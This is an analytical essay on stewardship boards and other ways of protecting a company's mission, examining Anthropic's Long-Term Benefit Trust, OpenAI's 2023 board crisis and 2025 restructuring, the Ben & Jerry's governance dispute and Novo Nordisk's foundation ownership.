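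If the empty seat leaves the trust with only three directors, and the chief executive still has a tie-breaking vote, the other three directors could send an amendment to shareholders over the objections of the trust's directors, and the founders could approve it. The trust could still use its class vote to defend the rights attached to its own share, but it might have no such vote on the company's purpose, because that is not a right of its class.

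### The employee check

Employees receive Class E shares, which have no financial value. Published descriptions of their role are short. Anthropic says on the cover of its prospectus that they carry votes "only on certain limited matters". Popular AI, which read the first version of the filing, calls these matters "specified protections". Zinner adds that one of the trust's four board seats has an additional approval requirement.

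This requirement reportedly works in three steps:

1. The trustees choose someone for the designated seat, or decide to dismiss the person who holds it without cause.
2. The board's nominating and governance committee considers the decision. If it agrees, the trustees get their way.
3. If the committee refuses, the question goes to the employees, who settle it with their Class E votes.

The descriptions by Anthropic, Popular AI and Zinner fit this account but do not confirm every step, so it is less certain than the rest of the structure.

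If the account is right, the trust can appoint three of the seven directors, one short of a majority, and has something closer to a power to nominate the fourth. In a serious dispute between the trust and the founders, that designated director could decide the vote, and the trustees cannot be sure of getting the person they want.

Suppose the empty seat was the designated one, and the trustees wanted to give it to a strict AI safety researcher. The committee could refuse, perhaps because it thought the researcher had too little experience of running a large company. If employees sided with the trustees, the researcher would join the board as the trust's fourth director. If they sided with the committee, the trustees would have to find someone else. Either way, the seat would stay empty during the dispute, prolonging the advantage that any tie-breaking rule gave the shareholders' directors.

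A check of this kind makes sense because the trustees choose their own successors and answer to no electorate. If they became careless, or if an outsider gained influence over them, nobody else could easily stop them from taking over the board. Employees are a sensible group to ask because they know the company well and many joined it for its mission. A power they can use only when the trust and the committee disagree disrupts the business less than an annual election would.

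The weakness is that employees reportedly cannot call a vote themselves. They decide only when the committee refuses the trust's choice, so they cannot stop a bad choice that the committee accepts. Daniela Amodei sits on the committee. Nasdaq normally expects companies to have an independent nominating committee, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which a single holder elects most of the directors. Reuters reported in the KSL article that Anthropic used this exemption to give Amodei her place. She can therefore help decide whether to contest the appointment of someone whose job would include supervising her.

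Employees are not neutral either, since they have their jobs and any shares they own to protect. At OpenAI in 2023, an employee revolt helped bring back Sam Altman. Anthropic's staff might well take the trust's side in a dispute about safety, but respected founders would have an advantage in a vote against trustees the staff seldom meet.

The vote would need a secret ballot, as any staff election does. If everyone receives the same number of Class E shares, an office assistant's vote counts as much as an engineer's, but if senior staff receive more, the vote will tilt towards management.

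Class E avoids the main problem at Ginkgo Bioworks, where the founders ended up with most of the votes in a class of stock meant for employees. Anthropic's co-founders cannot hold Class E, and the shares are worth nothing, so employees have no reason to sell them. But Anthropic's employees can apparently only settle a dispute over one board seat, whereas Ginkgo's class B shareholders and workers in large German companies fill board seats themselves.

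### Who has no vote

Anthropic has no members, so nobody votes in the way that people do in a cooperative or an association.

Using Claude does not give someone a vote. A user can buy a Class A share and vote like any other investor, but that vote has little effect. Lichtenberg quotes the filing's warning that Class A holders generally cannot affect the outcome of a shareholder vote "regardless of how they vote". The exception is when the founders are split.

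Partners own a large part of the company but have almost no votes. Zinner puts Amazon's stake at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4% after the offering, before a small dilution from extra shares. Both hold Class N shares, as do the seven companies that bought stock privately at the time of the listing: Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC Partners. A Class N share generally becomes a voting Class A share when its owner sells it to an unrelated buyer, so partners cannot use these shares to build influence themselves.

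This is a sensible way to raise money from suppliers without giving them board seats, but they still have leverage. Zinner explains that suppliers' contracts determine when Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Google still had $10 billion of such financing to provide after the listing, subject to conditions. Such contracts could give a partner more influence over a decision than a few per cent of the votes would, although Zinner found no evidence that any supplier had used them to pressure Anthropic.

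Communities have neither votes nor contracts. The trust is meant to look after their interests, and its trustees have relevant experience in fields such as global health and economic policy, but no community chose them. Anthropic has also put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, which will donate to charities and may support people whom AI has harmed, such as workers who lost their jobs to automation. The fund is separate from the trust, and its shares are Class N, so whoever runs it will have no say in choosing directors.

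### Can shareholders override the trust?

The best-known criticism of the trust is *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum and elsewhere. It argued that Anthropic's shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that the public could not tell how easily. Anthropic had not published the trust's rules. The post concluded that the company had not shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked.

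The criticism started from Anthropic's own announcement in 2023. Anthropic wanted to protect the trust from people who might try to get around it in a crisis, but doubted that anyone could design such a body correctly at the first attempt. It expected the trustees to agree to most changes, but it also included "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would rise as the trust gained seats. Anthropic did not give the thresholds, though shareholders could reach 67% of the votes much more easily than 90%.

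In the comments on *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, one reader suspected that Google and Amazon had more power than the trust or the employees, because otherwise they would not have invested. Another replied that investors often accept some risk of losing everything if the expected return is high enough, and that they might think it unlikely that anyone would ever stop Anthropic. The reply is the stronger argument, and by late 2026 Google and Amazon had indeed put billions of dollars into shares without ordinary votes.

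The charter from September 2026 answers part of the criticism. loops found no clause in it that would let other shareholders override the trust. The charter allowed the trust's stock to be converted into ordinary common stock, but only with the trust's consent and supermajorities of several other classes. If the failsafe still existed, it had to be in the trust agreement, which governs the trust and which Anthropic had not published.

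loops also found references to a "Voting Agreement" that the trust had apparently signed. This was not public either. Such an agreement might do no more than record which shareholders elect which directors, or it might commit the trustees to choose directors in a particular way. The charter alone therefore cannot show how free the trustees are. On 22 October, four days before the first public filing, Bilanz still described the trust's rules as undisclosed.

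The listing made the structure harder to change and gave the founders a central role in any change. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* that changing it would take substantial agreement among several parties. If shareholders can still remove the trust by a supermajority of general votes, outside investors now need the support of the founders, who hold 50.1%.

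The founders, on the other hand, would start with 50.1% of the votes. If the threshold were 75%, they would need about half of the Class A votes, which make up the other 49.9%. At 85%, they would need about 70% of them. Investors who wanted faster growth might willingly vote with the founders. These thresholds are only illustrations, and a separate vote for each class would produce a different result. But critics in 2024 worried that investors would remove the trust against the founders' wishes, and that has become less likely than the founders turning against the trust themselves.

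Anthropic has also considered what would happen if the trust lost its stock. It wrote in the filing that it wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", according to the Reuters report in KSL. Even if the Class T share passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, directors would still have to follow the rules on the company's public benefit purpose. This protection is modest, since Anthropic created the trust because those PBC duties are lenient.

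### Supporters and doubters

Anthropic's leaders argue that the people in charge should be those who care most about the mission. In the filing, they describe the seven co-founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". When Bernanke joined the trust, he said the effects of AI will depend partly on the institutions people build around it, and he praised Anthropic's structure as an attempt to make the benefits outweigh the risks. In a departing statement that Anthropic published, Zach Robinson, one of the first trustees, said he was impressed by how well the company's commitment to safety had lasted as it grew. These opinions are informed, but they all come from people whom Anthropic or its trustees selected.

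Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the structure was one of the most interesting experiments in corporate governance he had seen, but also a gamble on the character of five people. The founders helped select the first trustees. Frazier thought this could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. Both may be true, since founders naturally look for people who share their view of what the mission requires.

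Frazier also has a more practical doubt about who makes the final decision to release a powerful but dangerous model. He had not seen an explicit rule that managers must leave it to the board. If there is no such rule, Anthropic could release a model before the trust's directors had voted on it, and afterwards the trustees could only replace those directors or urge them to act. A written rule that sent releases above a stated level of risk to the board would close this gap without giving the trustees new powers.

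Other critics worry more about investors. Kahn reports complaints that the founders' votes and the trust together leave public shareholders with little say over strategy. Wise objects that shareholders cannot vote the founders out and so have to trust that they are suitable. This is a fair description, but Anthropic disclosed the arrangement before anyone bought a share in the offering, and unequal votes are now common. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock.

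The people the trust is supposed to protect, who bought nothing, have the stronger complaint. As loops argues, a company that claims to serve humanity should let the public see who controls it and on what terms. Publishing the trust agreement and the voting agreement would have little downside for Anthropic, and outsiders could then check whether shareholders can still remove the trust and how many votes they would need.

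## What happened when stewards clashed with managers and owners?

OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's both gave stewards substantial legal powers, but the stewards lost when they used them. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive in November 2023, and staff and a business partner forced the board to take him back even though they had no votes. Ben & Jerry's independent directors oversaw the ice-cream maker's social mission for twenty-five years. Then the company's owner, which held all the votes, changed the rules on who could be a director.

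### OpenAI before the crisis

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. It had no shareholders, and its directors chose their own successors. When research became too expensive for donors, OpenAI created for-profit subsidiaries, which sold equity to investors and gave some to staff. The nonprofit's board still controlled the whole group. OpenAI capped investors' returns at no more than a hundred times what they put in, and profits above the caps would go to the nonprofit. As *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* recounts, OpenAI's website advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

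Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI in early 2023. It also supplied the computing power OpenAI needed to train its models, but it had no seat on the board. OpenAI had no separate stewardship board at this time, so the same six directors guarded the mission and oversaw the business.

### Five days in November

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors voted to dismiss Sam Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. The other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. The four also removed Brockman as the board's chair, and he resigned the same day. In their announcement, they accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with the board but gave no examples. Microsoft heard the news minutes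 before the public did.

The dismissal was hard to attack legally, because investors had no vote on it and no shareholder could replace the directors. But Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. The signers included Mira Murati, whom the board had just made interim chief executive, and Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

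Many staff admired Altman, and they also had money at stake. Employees had been about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and no buyer would pay that for a company whose researchers were leaving.

The directors could have refused and kept the nonprofit, its name and its mission, but hardly anyone would have been left to do the work. The staff who left would probably have built similar models at Microsoft, without a nonprofit board above them. So a director who cared only about the mission had a reason to give in.

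They reached a deal late on 21 November. Altman returned as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Nobody could remove the old directors, so the deal needed their consent. In return, Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back at once, and Altman accepted an investigation by a law firm. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that the firm, WilmerHale, had found a breakdown in trust but no conduct that required his dismissal. Altman then rejoined the board along with three new directors.

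The evidence is mixed on whether this was a fight between safety and profit. *Amoral Drift* quotes a former director who said the aim was to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission. According to OpenAI's summary of the WilmerHale review, the old board had not acted out of concern about product safety or the company's finances. The directors' own complaint was about the chief executive's honesty. Toner later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. If so, the directors faced a basic problem for any board, a chief executive who controls what it knows, and they used their main sanction by dismissing him.

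The directors also used their power badly when they fired Altman. They had not lined up a successor who would stand by them, warned their largest partner, or given employees a reason to doubt Altman. Better preparation might have kept some of the staff on the board's side, but the company's researchers could still all have found work elsewhere within a week.

### The 2025 restructuring

OpenAI still needed far more money than its structure was designed to raise. In late 2024 it announced a restructuring plan. According to Weiss's *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, the plan would have transferred control of the business from the nonprofit to the for-profit side. It would also reportedly have removed the caps on investors' returns. In April 2025 the Not For Private Gain coalition, whose signatories included three Nobel laureates, asked the attorneys general of Delaware and California to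 stop the plan.

The attorneys general had leverage that the public lacked, because typically only a nonprofit's directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce the directors' duties. In May 2025, after discussions with both offices, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. It completed a revised restructuring on 28 October.

| | Before | After October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
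| Control of the business | The nonprofit's board ran the whole group | The OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, appoints and can remove the directors of a separate company |
| Investors' returns | Capped | Uncapped |
| The nonprofit's financial interest | Profits above the caps | About 26% of the shares, and a right to more if the share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years |
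| Directors' duty | The mission came first | The PBC balancing duty, except that only the mission counts in safety and security decisions |

At the time, OpenAI valued the foundation's stake at about $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27%, and staff and other investors had the rest. The foundation's power over board seats does not depend on the size of its stake, so later share sales can reduce its wealth without weakening its control.

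Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, published her conditions in a statement of no objection, and California's, Rob Bonta, signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. Besides the mission-only rule, the conditions covered OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which remains a committee of the foundation. It can require the company to reduce a risk, if necessary by halting the release of a model. OpenAI's old structure had not promised the public such a veto so clearly. The committee's chair may attend company board meetings as an observer but may not be a member of the board. OpenAI must also notify the Delaware attorney general before making significant changes to its governance.

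### What critics disliked

The critics' strongest point is that the foundation and the company have nearly the same directors. When the restructuring took effect, every director of the foundation except Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, was also a director of the company. If the company board approved a reckless release, the foundation should consider removing those directors, but nearly everyone voting would be deciding whether to dismiss themselves. The safety committee has a similar problem, because its members other than Kolter also sit on the company board.

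The attorneys general required the foundation to have, within a year, at least two directors who did not sit on the company board. Paul Christiano, the former Anthropic trustee, joined the foundation's board shortly before that deadline. On a board of eight, two outsiders can ask awkward questions and put their objections on record, but the other six can outvote them every time.

One advantage of overlap is that foundation directors who sit on the company board see its papers and hear its debates, so they don't depend on a summary from the chief executive. But Kolter's right to observe meetings gives him much of that information without making him responsible for the company's decisions. A foundation could give the same right to several directors, so OpenAI did not need this much overlap to keep the foundation informed.

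The other main complaint was about money. Under the old rules, the nonprofit would have received all further profit once investors had reached their caps. It now gets about $26 of every $100 that goes to shareholders, before any dilution. If OpenAI becomes as valuable as its leaders hope, the public may have given up an enormous sum. If profits never reach the caps, the nonprofit is better off with ordinary shares, which are worth something now. The fairness of the exchange depends heavily on which happens, and nobody could know that in 2025.

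OpenAI's leaders argued that the mission needed more capital than investors would supply on the old terms. SoftBank's funding terms were some evidence for this. The Japanese technology investor had agreed to lead a funding round of up to $40 billion, but could cut it to $20 billion if OpenAI failed to restructure by the end of 2025. OpenAI also argued that a valuable stake would make the foundation one of the best-funded charities in the world, and the foundation initially committed $25 billion to health research and protection against AI risks. Both arguments support giving investors ordinary shares, but neither is a reason for almost the same people to sit on both boards.

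### Musk's lawsuit

In 2024 Elon Musk, an early funder of the OpenAI nonprofit who by then owned a competitor, sued OpenAI and Altman. He alleged that they had betrayed the nonprofit mission by working with Microsoft to make money from the technology. A jury rejected the suit, in which Musk sought $150 billion, in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

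The verdict left the restructuring in place, but it resolved Musk's claims and did not establish that the foundation's directors are independent enough. People who doubt their independence will have to go to the attorneys general, who negotiated the conditions and can enforce them.

### What Ben & Jerry's negotiated

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978, and the company soon became known for political campaigns as well as ice cream. In April 2000 its board approved a takeover by Unilever, the consumer-goods group, for $43.60 a share. Unilever (2000) valued the deal at $326 million. Ben & Jerry's had made $13.5 million in operating income the year before, on sales of $237 million.

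To win the company, Unilever accepted unusual limits on its own power. CNN (2000) reported that Ben & Jerry's would keep an independent board of eleven members. The merger agreement, which Cohen (2022), in *Declaration of Ben Cohen With Exhibits*, later submitted to a court, was with Conopco, a Unilever subsidiary. The independent directors' lawyers describe its main terms in Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026):

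- The board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and for the integrity of the brand.
- It could stop the chief executive from introducing a product, changing product standards, approving marketing or licensing the trademark.
- The independent directors, who held most of the seats, named their own successors, and Unilever had to elect them. Unilever could choose one director itself.
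- Unilever could remove an independent director only if a majority of the independent directors asked for it in writing.
- Unilever could replace the chief executive, but had to consult in good faith first.

The "independent board" was legally the company board of a subsidiary, so these stewards sat on the company board rather than overseeing it from a separate body. They were a self-perpetuating body with something very close to appointing power, and they could veto a list of decisions. They did not control the whole business and could not choose its chief executive.

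All these rights came from a contract. Unilever owned every share, and unlike Anthropic's trust, the independent directors had no special class of stock to protect them. Ronald Soiefer, then Unilever's chief counsel, nevertheless said that the board would last in perpetuity: "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock." Food Online (2000) reported that two members of the board could also sue Unilever, at Unilever's expense, if it broke the agreement.

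### Twenty years of peace, then a boycott

The arrangement worked fairly well for two decades. According to the plaintiffs, the board prevented the closure of a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, resisted the use of cheaper ingredients and adopted a standard that excluded genetically modified ingredients. These wins were useful and cost Unilever relatively little.

Then the board decided to stop selling ice cream in Israeli settlements in the occupied West Bank, which Ben & Jerry's announced in July 2021. Several American state pension funds sold their Unilever investments or cut back their business with the group, and some shareholders sued Unilever for not warning them. JTA's *Unilever wins pensioner shareholder case over Ben and Jerry's Israel boycott* explains why they lost. The board had voted for the boycott a year before the announcement, but the judge, Lorna Schofield, found that Unilever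 had kept operational control over whether to carry it out. The stewards could decide what the mission required, but they depended on the owner to act on it.

In 2022 Unilever sold the brand's rights in the region without the independent directors' consent. The directors sued that July and settled in December. Unilever promised to respect the board's authority and to seek its approval for decisions that affected the social mission. It also agreed to pay $5 million to organisations chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and $20 million over at least ten years to Canaan Fair Trade, a company that works with Palestinian farmers.

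The settlement did not hold, and the directors sued again in November 2024. They have added to their complaint several times since. They allege that Unilever blocked four statements about the war in Gaza, beginning with a call for a ceasefire in December 2023, and threatened to dismantle the board. They also say Unilever stopped a post for Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025 because the text mentioned him. Unilever denies censoring the company.

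The independent directors seem to have had support inside Ben & Jerry's. They say that managers helped write the blocked statements and that Dave Stever, the chief executive, tried to cooperate with the board. According to the plaintiffs, Peter ter Kulve, who ran Unilever's ice-cream business, told Stever in February 2024, "You need to fix your board," and said he would otherwise get rid of the directors or fire him. In March 2025 Unilever gave the board four days to respond to its plan to replace Stever. Unilever maintains that he resigned voluntarily. If the plaintiffs are right, the duty to consult gave the directors no way to protect a manager who had sided with them.

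Unilever also had influence over the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a charity that depended on its money. After the lawsuit began, Unilever demanded the foundation's first audit in twenty-four years and held back most of a scheduled payment until the audit was over. The plaintiffs call the audit a pretext and say it found no wrongdoing. The company says the audit was good governance before a corporate separation and that the foundation was fully funded in 2025 (The Shelby Report, 2025).

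### How to remove directors without removing them

Unilever spun off its ice-cream business on 6 December 2025 as The Magnum Ice Cream Company, which became the owner of Ben & Jerry's. Magnum had told investors that the spin-off would not change the brand's governance. Within about ten days of the spin-off, Magnum had changed the rules for serving on the brand's board.

The merger agreement restricted the removal of independent directors, so Magnum changed who was eligible to be one. The new rules limited directors to nine years and counted years already served, which put three directors, including Mittal, over the limit. BNN Bloomberg's *Ben & Jerry's ousts board chair Mittal as it sets new term limits* (2025) reported that Mittal had been on the board since 2007 and earlier that month had refused to resign. Directors under the limit had to confirm that they would comply with Magnum's code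 of conduct. The plaintiffs object that the code would have given Magnum control over directors' personal phones.

The independent directors had also named a new director, Chris Miller, who used to run the company's campaigns. The plaintiffs say that Magnum's chief executive called this "excellent news", and that days later Magnum applied the amended rules retroactively to keep Miller out. They also allege that Magnum changed the quorum so the board could meet without any independent directors.

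By 23 January 2026, six of Ben & Jerry's eight directors were gone. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported that the remaining two were linked to the parent company and to Unilever, still a major shareholder in the parent.

The company presented all this as routine. Jochanan Senf, who had replaced Stever, said that the changes would increase transparency and accountability. VermontBiz's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation wins court ruling in lawsuit against Unilever/Magnum* carried a statement from the owner's side that they were "wholly aligned with the merger agreement". A body that chooses its own members and has no term limits can grow stale. The nine-year limit matches a threshold in Britain's corporate governance code, which treats longer service as a possible threat to a director's independence. Mittal had served for eighteen years.

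But the limit's timing and retroactive effect make it hard to see as a routine governance change. The plaintiffs point out that Ben & Jerry's is a Vermont company and that Unilever, which is British, had not claimed in twenty-five years that such a limit applied. A limit that counted only future service would have renewed the board gradually and let the independent directors choose each successor. Because this one also counted past service, it removed the chair at once, during the board's lawsuit against the owner.

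Magnum has also accused Mittal of "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" conduct, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). The independent directors had disputed earlier accusations at length in Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Refutation of Allegations Against A Mittal and Foundation* (2026). Mittal is suing both companies for defamation, arguing that they set out to discredit her because she supports Palestinian rights. Even if Magnum's accusations were true, the merger agreement left it to the other independent directors to ask for her removal.

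### Who may sue

On 21 August 2026 a federal judge in New York, Kevin Castel, dismissed seven of the ten claims in the directors' lawsuit and part of an eighth. Most of these concerned how Ben & Jerry's operates, according to *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism* (Stempel, 2026). Castel held that the merger agreement gave neither the independent directors nor the foundation the right to sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. He did not decide that Unilever had respected the social mission.

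This result is odd, because the sellers had boasted of a right to sue. The most likely explanation is that the right belonged to the two board members whom Food Online mentioned in 2000, not to the independent directors as a group. If so, the people with the most reason to enforce the agreement could not sue to do it. Ben & Jerry's itself could hardly sue in their place, because its owner appoints its chief executive and now influences its board.

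Two claims survived in full, both over payments that Unilever allegedly missed under the settlement: $2.5 million to Ben & Jerry's and $2 million for Palestinian almond farmers. Castel also let the directors challenge the new eligibility rules, which is the more important issue for other companies. If an owner can lawfully disqualify directors it has promised not to remove, the promise gives them very little protection unless the contract also bars changes to the eligibility rules. Magnum replaced Unilever as the main defendant.

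Magnum acted before the outcome was known. Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's announced three new directors for the independent board and said it intended to replace the foundation altogether. Wells-Spackman (2026), in *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, quotes a spokesperson as saying that the appointments gave the company the governance that the merger agreement required. Cohen called them improper. The plaintiffs read the agreement as letting sitting independent directors name new ones. On that reading, the independent board was self-perpetuating and could not restart itself once all those directors had gone.

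The foundation announced that it would close by the end of 2026 because Magnum had cut its funding. Magnum disputes this account. In July it had said that it was "firmly committed" to funding the foundation (Harvey, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*). The lawsuit was still running on 1 December, when *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner* (Brady, 2026) described Senf's regular and sometimes difficult breakfasts with Cohen.

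Ben & Jerry's still supports political causes. It backs refugees in Britain, and Senf has spoken publicly about democracy and the American midterm elections. Sales grew by 9% over the first nine months of 2026. But managers now decide which causes to support, and they answer to Magnum. For Cohen, the test is whether the company will still "take stands that not everybody agrees with". The original board existed largely for those cases, since an owner doesn't need independent directors to make it support a popular cause.

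### Does money pull companies away from their mission?

The phrase "amoral drift" comes from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who imagined a company with many small shareholders who would prefer it to behave well. A bidder offers to buy their shares at a higher price and plans to raise profits by polluting. Each shareholder's decision makes almost no difference, so few feel responsible for the pollution, and most sell. Directors who expect such a bid will start polluting first to keep their jobs. Many directors also believe, wrongly in Hart and Zingales's view, that the law requires them to maximise the share price.

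OpenAI and Anthropic both took the usual step of taking power away from shareholders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that shareholders were the wrong threat to guard against. The chapter predicts that both companies will drift from their purpose anyway, because their superstakeholders, the researchers and technology partners with a stake in future profits, can get what they want without a vote by threatening to leave.

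OpenAI's five days in November fit the argument closely. Researchers with equity and a partner with computing power defeated a board that no shareholder controlled. The episode doesn't show why the staff revolted. They may have wanted to protect the value of their shares, or trusted Altman, or been angry at directors who would not explain themselves. Any of these motives would have led them to sign the same letter. If loyalty to Altman mattered more than equity, paying staff in cash would not have saved the board, and a chief executive whom the staff distrusted might have been easy to dismiss.

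The 2025 restructuring is better evidence of drift, because the pressure was plainly financial and the caps on profit disappeared. Yet the nonprofit kept control that OpenAI had planned to take from it, and gained a written veto over unsafe releases. *Amoral Drift* appeared before OpenAI reversed that plan, and expected the conversion to give the business wide latitude to weigh its mission against profit. It discussed the attorneys general mainly as people who could sue over directors' duties. In 2025 they achieved a lot by withholding their consent, and a company can't avoid needing that consent by hiring different staff or finding another investor.

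The staff of Ben & Jerry's did not push it towards profit, so the case does not fit the chapter's version of the theory. Several of them seem to have lost their jobs or prospects for siding with the stewards. The pressure came from the owner, which had its own investors to satisfy. That is closer to the danger that Hart and Zingales first described, although the pension funds that sold their shares objected to the boycott itself, not to its effect on profits. *Amoral Drift* limits its claim to private AI companies, so the Ben & Jerry's case cannot refute it. But AI companies that list their shares will have to deal with pressure from both staff and investors.

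### Do such structures suit start-ups?

Gad Weiss, a legal scholar at New York University, asks whether governments should encourage or even require AI companies to adopt structures like these. Weiss sets two conditions. The structure has to change what the company does about safety and ethics, and it must not drive away so much money and talent that society loses more than it gains. Weiss thinks the best-known examples struggle to meet either one.

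One weakness is that investors, partners and founders have informal power over the stewards. Whatever a start-up's charter says, they control the capital, computing power and knowledge it needs. Even stewards who sincerely want to serve the public may give way if the company would otherwise fail. OpenAI's directors faced almost exactly this choice in 2023.

The second weakness is competence. A company can release something dangerous because its managers are greedy or because they fail to notice the danger. Outsiders with no shares are less likely to be greedy, but they know less than the founders, so they may be worse at noticing danger. OpenAI's crisis gives this some support, since the directors handled the dismissal poorly and had long lacked information. But that lack of information was part of their complaint. If managers withhold information from directors, the answer may be stronger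 rights to information rather than fewer outside directors.

Weiss is also sceptical of profit caps. Large technology companies often invest in AI start-ups to get early access to technology and talent, or to find customers for their own products, and a cap on dividends does not limit those benefits. When Microsoft offered jobs to OpenAI's staff, its returns on its OpenAI shares were capped, but what it could have earned by employing OpenAI's researchers was not. Weiss adds that investors who cannot share in a large future gain have less reason to accept a loss today, and strict safety standards often require such a loss.

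The argument that unusual structures may deter investors, which Weiss makes, is weaker. SoftBank's conditions show that at least one large investor cared. But Microsoft put $10 billion into OpenAI when the caps and the nonprofit's control were both in force, and Anthropic raised far more in 2026 with its trust in place. Investors will evidently accept such structures at a company they badly want to own part of. Weiss's claim is about most AI start-ups, though, which have much less bargaining power, and the experience of OpenAI and Anthropic doesn't show whether it is true of them.

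Weiss concludes that policymakers should look past formal features and examine who really holds power in each company. That is sound advice for OpenAI in 2023, but the Ben & Jerry's case shows the risk of taking it too far. Its independent directors had informal power through a famous founder, loyal managers and customers who liked the company's politics. They still lost their seats, because the owner held all the shares and could change the bylaws, and because the contract apparently gave the right to sue to the wrong people. Daily Journal's *When 'mission protection' meets M&A reality* (2026) reports that corporate lawyers now ask whether the structure was built to last. The drafters of the Ben & Jerry's structure could have put the independent directors' rights into a class of shares, barred changes to the eligibility rules without their consent, and let any one of them go to court. A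 founder can get formal protections like these only before the sale, while the buyer still wants something from the founder.

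## How do stewardship boards compare with other ways of protecting a mission?

Long before AI companies existed, founders protected a mission by giving their shares to a foundation or trust, keeping most of the votes, or setting up a company that nobody could own. The table compares these arrangements with a stewardship board. A golden share carries a veto over a few decisions, and a company limited by guarantee has members instead of shareholders.

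| Arrangement | Who chooses directors | Who profits | Stakeholders with a vote | What the veto covers | Who can undo it | Raising money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stewardship board (Anthropic's trust) | Stewards choose some or most | Shareholders | Depends on who chooses the stewards | Whatever the charter lists | Shareholders, if they have an override | Possible for a company that investors badly want |
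| Foundation ownership (Novo Nordisk) | The foundation, apart from staff seats | The foundation and outside shareholders | Staff and outside investors | Anything that needs a shareholder vote | Almost nobody, because the foundation must keep control | Fairly easy, up to a limit |
| Perpetual purpose trust (Patagonia) | The trustees | A nonprofit | None | Anything that needs a shareholder vote | The trustees, within the terms of the trust | Hard |
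| Golden share (Ecosia) | The voting owners, usually founders and managers | The purpose | Managers or staff who hold voting shares | A sale of the company or a change to its basic rules | Nobody, without the golden shareholder's consent | Hard if profits must stay with the purpose |
| Founder control (Meta) | The founder | All shareholders | Investors, whom the founder can outvote | Anything that needs a shareholder vote | The founder | Easy |
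| Company limited by guarantee (Bupa) | The members | Nobody | Members | Changes to the company's rules | A large majority of members | Loans and retained profits only |
| Cooperative | The members | The members | Members | Changes to the company's rules | A large majority of members | Hard |
| Advisory council (Google in 2019) | The council has no say | Shareholders | None | Nothing | The company | No effect |

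### A foundation with most of the votes

A nonprofit, the Novo Nordisk Foundation, controls Novo Nordisk, the Danish company that makes the diabetes and weight-loss drugs Ozempic and Wegovy. It does so through a holding company, Novo Holdings, which reports that it has 28.1% of the drugmaker's shares and 77.3% of the votes. The difference comes from two classes of stock. According to Novo Nordisk's *Ownership and share model*, A shares carry ten times as many votes as B shares, Novo Holdings owns all the A shares, and the foundation's articles forbid their sale.

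If an owner's shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, the owner needs just over 9% of the capital for a majority of the votes. The published figures imply that the foundation's A shares make up about 24% of Novo Nordisk's capital. The company could therefore issue B shares to outsiders until it had about 2.7 times as many shares as now, and only then would the foundation lose its majority. An AI company with the same structure could raise a lot of money, but not an unlimited amount, without its foundation losing control. Anthropic's trust has no such limit, because its single share lets it elect a majority of directors however many other shares exist.

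The foundation used its power in the autumn of 2025, soon after Novo Nordisk replaced its chief executive. Fortune (2025) reported a boardroom dispute over the pace of change. The company board wanted to add a few people with new skills and keep some continuity, while the foundation wanted "a more extensive reconfiguration", according to Nordic Life Science's *New members elected to Novo Nordisk’s Board of Directors*. On 21 October the chair, Helge Lund, announced that he and six other directors would leave. On 14 November shareholders elected four new directors. The new chair was Lars Rebien Sørensen, a former chief executive of the company who also chaired the foundation.

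The change to Novo Nordisk's board took 24 days, whereas stewards who can fill seats only as directors' terms end may need two years to get a majority. Novo Nordisk's staff elect some of the directors but had no way to stop the change. Nordic Life Science's *Novo Nordisk Board Members leave* (2025) lists four staff-elected directors who stayed on and held four of the nine seats after the election.

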